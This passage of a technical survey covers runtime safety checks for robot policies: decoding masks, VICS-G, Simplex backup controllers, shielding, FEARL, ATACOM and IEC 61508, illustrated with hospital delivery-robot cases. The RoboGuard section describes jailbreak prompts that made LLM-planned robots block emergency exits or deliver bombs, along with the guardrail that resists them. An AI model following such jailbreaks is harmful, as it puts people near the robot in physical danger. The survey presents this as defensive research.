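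The correction for the future is a fixed value for each type of action, such as 0.35 for turning and –0.10 for driving backward, minus points for recent repetitions and failed attempts. The local safety score similarly penalises recent harm and repeated failures. VICS-G therefore treats failure in the last few steps as a sign that the same action will lead nowhere. The correction is not a prediction, and Nguyen's team states that it is not a calibrated estimate of *Z*. In addition, if the gate accepts an action that leads to a dead end, that action is never scored.

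The team tested VICS-G on three household tasks, each with a policy trained only for the task and one also trained for safety. This gave six settings with 160 to 200 runs per method. Cost is the average safety cost per run, mainly from collisions and damage:

| Task and training | Success, policy alone | Success, VICS-G | Cost, policy alone | Cost, VICS-G | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
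| Pick up an object, task only | 89.4% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 1.63 | 1.9% |
| Pick up an object, with safety | 92.5% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 14.1% |
| Find an object, task only | 78.0% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 3.39 | 57.5% |
| Find an object, with safety | 85.0% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.86 | 23.7% |
| Fetch an object, task only | 48.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 10.78 | 28.4% |
| Fetch an object, with safety | 57.0% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 3.01 | 13.3% |

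Violations fell in all six settings, by 1.9 to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of that of the policy alone. The smallest reduction was only five violations in 160 runs.

A version of SafeDec's soft reweighting reduced the safety cost further in every setting, by 36 to 88%, but success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points. Part of the reduction came from runs that ended early. In one run where a robot had to find an apple, the policy alone kept driving it into the same obstruction and failed at a cost of 23. With soft reweighting, the robot stopped before finding the apple, at a cost of 3. With VICS-G, it turned away from the obstruction and reached the apple at a cost of 11. A hospital that compared only safety costs would choose soft reweighting, even though it completes fewer tasks.

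The evidence for the correction itself is weak. When the team removed it and kept everything else, the differences in cost and violations were small enough to be due to chance in all six settings. In the object-finding task without safety training, success was 3 points higher without the correction. Most of the benefit probably comes from the gate and the local score, which stop the robot from repeating failed actions.

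The team also tried real lookahead in a simulator, in a version called VICS-R. Once per run, it compared up to three actions by simulating four continuations of each. The number of fetching tasks completed without any safety cost rose from 48 to 52 out of 172, which may be chance. Four continuations give only a very rough estimate of an action's chance of safe completion. The paper includes a formula for a number of continuations that is guaranteed to be enough. If every action has at least a 30% chance of safe completion and the best of three leads by a factor of 1.65, that number is about 1,900 per action for 95% confidence, though far fewer might be enough in practice.

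### A guarantee or a measured improvement

The two methods suit different situations. Yüksel and Aksaray's mask prevents every violation if the map and the motion model are right. VICS-G needs neither, but it guarantees nothing. With VICS-G, the fetching robot without safety training still had an average cost of almost 11 per run. VICS-G also couldn't help the delivery robot, because its score doesn't depend on deadlines.

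VICS-G also relies on assumptions. In the tests, the simulator supplied the safety costs, visible objects and distance to the target, which a real robot would have to measure. However, Nguyen's team tested it with inaccurate movements, while Yüksel and Aksaray report no such test. With random errors of about 10% in the size of each movement, a version that also compared commanded with actual movements had a 16% lower cost than the policy alone and about the same success.

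In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) measured how accurate a prediction has to be when a robot arm handles objects. The software tried out the policy's next half second of movement in an exact copy of the simulator. If it predicted a violation, such as a knocked object, it tried 15 alternatives from the same policy. With the policy π<sub>0.5</sub> on a set of longer tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%.

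Learned models could not replace the simulator. Bolla trained several to predict violations and measured how often they rated an unsafe case as riskier than a safe one, where guessing would score 50%. Across different situations, the best scored 86%, but when comparing possible movements in the same situation, the models scored only 55 to 56%. They could detect that the robot was in danger but could not reliably identify which movements would avoid it, and a mask has to do the latter. A high overall score for detecting danger is therefore weak evidence that a model can choose actions.

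Small errors in the simulator's starting state also reduced the safety gain. A typical error of 3 millimetres in the objects' positions removed 70% of the gain on one set of tasks and 34% on the longer tasks. A hospital robot that only has to stay out of a room can tolerate much larger errors than an arm that reaches between glasses. The exact simulation was also too slow for real use. It took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first movement looked unsafe, but the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

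### When every action is forbidden

A robot has to act from where it is even if the mask forbids every action, since doing nothing is also an action. It can't delete what it has done and start again, as a text engine can when it reaches a dead end.

Under Yüksel and Aksaray's assumptions, the set of allowed actions is never empty, because the secondary policy's next action always passes the test. If the set is empty, the map, the motion model or another assumption must be wrong, and the software should report this to staff immediately. Their method then follows the secondary policy, but only until the deadline. If the delivery robot has no spare steps and loses one on a wet floor, it is still one step from the charger at step 60, when the main policy takes over again and may drive it away. A developer who expects the battery to last a little longer than planned could let the secondary policy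 continue until the robot reaches the charger.

VICS-G keeps the policy's original action if no alternative passes its checks, so the robot may carry out the action that the gate flagged. This fallback keeps the robot working after a false alarm, but it removes the protection in the situations with the fewest safe options.

The safety filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) triggers an emergency stop if it finds no action that keeps a robot's gripper clear of obstacles. Stopping is often right for an arm above a table, but it makes the failure certain for the delivery robot, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air.

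Bolla's tests show that empty sets can be common. On one set of tasks, in 43% of the cases where the policy's first choice was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives was safe either. The software then also tried two simple movements, lifting the arm straight up and lifting it away from the nearest object. These lifts helped more than choosing among the policy's own suggestions. Trying only the lifts whenever the first choice looked unsafe was almost as safe as the full method, within 0.8 points on one set of tasks and 3.5 on the other. If a policy's suggestions are all similar, drawing more of them may not produce a safe one.

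A robot can also prepare for an empty set by always keeping a complete plan in reserve. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) applies this approach to robots that use up a resource, such as battery charge, and can renew it only in certain places. The robot adopts a new plan only if the plan stays within space it already knows to be safe and ends at a known renewal site before the resource runs out. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that met both conditions. In the paper's simulation, an aircraft flies without satellite navigation, so the error in its estimated position grows until it passes a visual landmark. The aircraft always has a valid route to one.

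This method doesn't need a complete map at the start, because the robot can add safe areas and places of renewal as it discovers them. But the method requires a valid first plan, accurate steering and safe areas that stay safe. For example, if the delivery robot has adopted its plan and someone then parks a bed across the corridor to the only known charger, the reserve plan will steer the robot into the bed.

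## Combining constrained decoding with independent safety checks

If the delivery robot's reserve plan leads it into a parked bed, a contact switch on its bumper can still cut power to the motor, because the switch uses neither the plan nor the map. Developers can enforce a rule at different points, and each point gives the check different information:

| When the check runs | What it can use | What it assumes | What happens if it finds a violation |
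|---|---|---|---|
| During generation | The unfinished output and the model's probabilities | The rule is right, and so are any map and dynamics model behind it | The model writes something else, and nobody notices unless the engine keeps a record |
| On the finished output | The whole order or plan | The reference data are right, and the machine will do what the output describes | Software holds the output, repairs it or sends it to a person |
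| During the action | Sensor readings, such as speed or flow | The sensors are right, and there is still time to reach a safe state | The machine stops or a backup controller takes over |

Suppose the hospital's order goes to an infusion pump. A mask can ensure that the dose is a number, a pharmacy program can compare the order with the patient's other medicines, and a flow sensor can detect when the pump delivers twice the programmed rate. If the mask misses an error, the later checks may still catch it, but an error that the flow sensor misses reaches the patient. None of the three would catch a misheard dose that is within the usual range.

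### A trusted backup controller

Engineers supervised components they could not verify long before language models existed. The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, credits to Sha (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that chooses which one runs the machine. Simplex was originally designed to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems. The Boeing 777 pairs a sophisticated new flight controller with an older one based on the 747's, according to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's work.

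The monitor has to switch while the backup controller can still succeed. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second, the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the backup controller brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. The robot then needs this distance to stop:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 \text{ metres}$$

If engineers have certified the brakes for only half that deceleration, the monitor must switch 2.2 metres before an obstacle, and the robot may never get close enough to a bedside to deliver anything. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe this as the main limit of Simplex. Their design chooses among several backup controllers to give the main controller more room. Safety filters, which adjust individual commands instead of handing over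 control, have a different drawback: they can chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. (The filter in SafeDec's comparison, which replaced unsafe actions with a turn on the spot, was a simple relative of Simplex.)

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Simplex limits what the main controller may do but leaves it unverified. Safety therefore depends on both the monitor and the backup controller being correct. Mehmood and colleagues (2021) propose a version in which the backup controller can be unverified too. The backup controller supplies a sequence of commands, and the decision module keeps a stored sequence ready, much like the reserve plan in the last section.

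### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can run before the learned policy and give it a list of safe actions, which is equivalent to a mask. It can also run after the policy and replace only unsafe actions. If the policy ranks its actions, this second kind of shield selects the highest-ranked safe one, so the result matches greedy decoding with a mask.

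In one example, a safety check called a shield restricts the controller of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres, so the shield forbids it when the tank contains more than 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

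The software finds such limits by treating control as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model permits. It then allows only actions after which the controller can still win. This is a stronger test than simulating a single future, as the secondary policy in the last section does, and it forbids no more than the model requires. The game for the tank has 602 states.

The shield's guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. If the real tank does something the model rules out, such as filling at 3 litres per second, the algorithm counts the game as won, so the tank's shield allows every action from then on. A developer should make any observation that contradicts the model trigger an alarm and a fallback.

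### Why a shared map or schema defeats both checks

A second check adds little protection against errors in anything it shares with the first:

| What both checks use | Error | Why both checks pass | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The schema | Someone enters a maximum dose of 1,000 instead of 100 | The validator reads the same maximum | A limit that a pharmacist has set separately in the pump |
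| The map | A new partition is missing | The planned route is clear on the map | A distance sensor |
| The dynamics model | It assumes a dry floor | Both predict that the robot will stop in time | A measurement of how fast the robot is actually slowing down |

Suppose a mask and a separate monitor each miss one hazard in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard one time in 10,000. If a tenth of the mask's misses come from errors in a map that the monitor also uses, both miss about 11 in 10,000. Making the monitor's own software perfect would only reduce this to 10 in 10,000.

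A validator that uses the same schema can still catch output that breaks rules the decoding engine has dropped, but it cannot catch a mistake in the schema itself.

The same problem affects identical copies of a component. According to *GURU*, the main concern about digital controls in nuclear plants is software faults that every copy shares, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that using different algorithms or sensors also reduces the chance of a shared failure in learned components. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, list further ways to make components differ, including separate teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware. For a constrained decoder, the most useful difference is probably a separate source for the rule's data, since a second team working from the same wrong map would reproduce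 its errors.

### A part small enough to verify

A large robot policy is far too complex for current tools to verify. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore proposes FEARL, a design that splits the policy in two. A large model processes the images and the instruction and condenses them into 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small neural network, with only two layers of 32 units, then chooses the action from these numbers and the readings of dedicated safety sensors, such as laser distance measurements.

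Before the robot goes into service, a verification program searches for regions of sensor readings in which the small network never chooses an unsafe action, whatever numbers the large model sends. A hallucination by the large model therefore cannot cause a violation there. Outside these certified regions, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The table gives simulation results in percentages:

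| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2 | 80.1 | 68.2 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

Corsi and colleagues call the loss of performance small, but with SmolVLA, an existing robot policy, success fell by 12 points even though the shield replaced only 1.1% of actions. Blocking a few steps at a doorway can keep a robot from reaching its destination.

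The certificate is also statistical. The verification program's target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is wrongly certified. That 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, so a robot could encounter wrongly certified inputs more than 0.5% of the time if they are common in its operation.

On a real robot, the shielded policy had no collisions in 18 runs, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without the shield. Both versions completed 61.1% of the runs. With so few runs, the true collision rate under the shield could be as high as 15% (at 95% confidence). The small network and the shield use the same safety sensors, so both would miss an obstacle below the laser beams. FEARL cannot yet enforce rules that require understanding the scene, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

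### Rules that depend on the scene

RoboGuard aims at rules of that kind. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed it for robots whose plans come from a language model, and in particular for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Earlier attacks had made robots block emergency exits and deliver bombs. RoboGuard works on the finished plan:

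1. Before the robot starts, a developer writes general rules in English, such as "don't block exits", and describes what the robot can do.
2. While it runs, a separate language model reads these rules and the robot's current map of objects and regions. It reasons about them in writing and turns them into temporal logic, such as a ban on stopping in a particular hallway.
3. Another program translates the proposed plan into the same notation and constructs a plan that obeys the bans and otherwise stays as close as possible to the proposal.

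The separate model never receives the user's prompt, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner does not reach it directly. Under attack, the robot carried out less than 2.5% of unsafe plans, down from 92%, with no loss of performance on safe plans.

This is a measured rate, not a guarantee. The logic in step 3 is exact, but a language model writes the formulas in step 2, and no expert reviews them before the software enforces them. RoboGuard also depends on the robot's own map, so it can't protect a person missing from the map. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) later argued for several layers of such guardrails in *Beyond alignment*.

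### Bending a movement away from obstacles

ATACOM acts later still, on each movement command. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, place it after a policy that produces continuous movements. It calculates a new command from the policy's command *a* and the robot's state *s*:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a$$

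The matrix *B* reshapes the policy's command so that the robot moves along the boundary of the permitted space instead of through it. If the policy sends the hand diagonally down towards a table, the hand slows its descent and keeps moving sideways. The first term compensates for motion that the robot would make anyway, and the second pushes the robot back if a disturbance has carried it over a boundary. In the experiments, the policy issued commands 15 times per second, while ATACOM updated its correction 60 times per second.

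Tölle's team tested this with the policy π<sub>0</sub> on a real arm that had to pick up objects and put them in a box. The arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles without ATACOM. Adding it kept every run within the limits and raised the average time only from 23 to 25 seconds. Success also improved on the easiest task, because the hand no longer struck the table before grasping. In simulated air hockey, a policy trained only on safe demonstrations still broke the limits heavily until the team added ATACOM.

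ATACOM needs the robot's exact state, a model of its motion and a formula for every obstacle. In the tests, the researchers themselves drew the boxes around the obstacles so that the boxes would be reliable. The tests therefore show that ATACOM keeps the robot out of the boxes when they are correct, but they don't measure how often a camera system would produce correct boxes.

A learned model can still help choose among actions that such a geometric check allows. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use a learned model to rank candidate actions, but it cannot override the fixed check's rejections. In simulation, this raised task success by 7 points over the fixed check alone.

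### What IEC 61508 asks of a safety function

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in all industries. It defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to a specific hazardous event (quoted in Egawa and Mariani). An emergency stop is a typical example. Engineers identify the hazards, decide how much each risk must be reduced, and assign the function a matching safety integrity level (SIL). They must then show that random hardware failures are rare enough and that their development process has kept out design errors.

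A third edition is close to publication, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC (2026), its first part adds more detailed requirements on competence and new ones on the independence of those doing assurance work. The second part adds requirements on common cause failures, the shared failures described above.

A mask that enforces JSON syntax does not fit the definition, because a missing bracket is not a hazardous event and a well-formed order is not a safe state. A mask that keeps a robot away from a staircase comes closer, since it addresses a specific hazard. Being part of the control software does not rule it out, because the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers control systems as well as separate protection systems.

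The robot stays off the stairs only if the position estimate, the map, the mask, the server that runs the model and the motor controller all work. BSI notes that the standard can apply to part of a safety function but does not give that part a final SIL. A supplier could therefore offer evidence about a decoding engine, such as the machine-checked proof for GreatGramma's masks, but could not sell a "SIL 2 mask" that makes any robot safe.

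The draft also sorts AI-related software into three technology classes. It applies directly to class I, and to class II together with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts of which were still in draft in 2026. The draft scope of the first part does not cover class III software. A developer might argue that a masking engine is ordinary software even if the model beside it is not, but would then have to show that no fault in the model's software can bypass the mask. Using a learned dynamics model in the check would weaken the argument, because the check itself would then contain AI.

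Experts disagree about how far to allow such designs. Egawa and Mariani present three patterns from a draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety: a conventional backup, a supervisor that restricts the AI to a safe subset of actions, and redundant AI components. The second pattern closely resembles the mask used in constrained decoding, and the version of the report published in 2024 includes supervision with constraints among its methods.

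Steimers and Bömer, of the German accident insurers' safety institute, criticised the draft more strongly. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, they note that the draft treats AI inside a safety function as highly critical but does not account for the actual risk of the whole system. They also object that the technology classes depend on whether software can meet safety standards rather than on how the technology works.

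CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance for factories and utilities from security agencies in seven countries. Marcus Fowler, a security company executive, told SC Media that the document urges caution about safety decisions that rely primarily on language models (*CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*).

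The guidance planned in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* treats AI within a safety function separately from conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The second arrangement makes the developer's safety case much easier. The decoding mask is then part of the ordinary control system and reduces the frequency of dangerous commands, while the safety claim is based on a separate monitor with its own sensor. The monitor's safety integrity level (SIL) should not depend on the mask unless the mask has passed the same assessment.

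### What an assessor would ask

An assessor examining the delivery robot's mask would first ask where its rule came from. Each forbidden area should correspond to an identified hazard, and a named person should approve every change. If a language model translated the rule, as in RoboGuard, the assessor needs to know who checks the translation, because unchecked formulas allowed violations in the safety-chip experiment.

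The tests should cover both harmless actions that the mask must allow and dangerous ones that it must block. They should also include deliberate faults, such as a shifted map, a worn wheel or a schema that lacks a data type. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and an assessor would want to know which of these supports each claim. SafeDec's 200 runs per policy without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of up to 1.5%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent runs without a violation.

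For every assumption, the developer should be able to explain how staff would find out that it no longer holds. Zhong and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover unexpected loads, sensor blind spots or obstacles that change shape. The delivery robot could compare its predicted position with a separate measurement of its position after every step and stop if the two differ by more than the safety margin.

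The log should contain the action or text the model would have chosen, what replaced it, the version of the rule, and the sensor readings at that moment. For text, it should also record the feasible mass. Zhong and colleagues have the robot stop when no action passes their check, then back up, look for a new plan, and finally call a person and save its recent observations. They report how often the robot reaches each stage, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use. If the delivery robot's mask intervened twice a day before a software update and forty times a day after it, the hospital would have reason to investigate before any robot reached the stairs.
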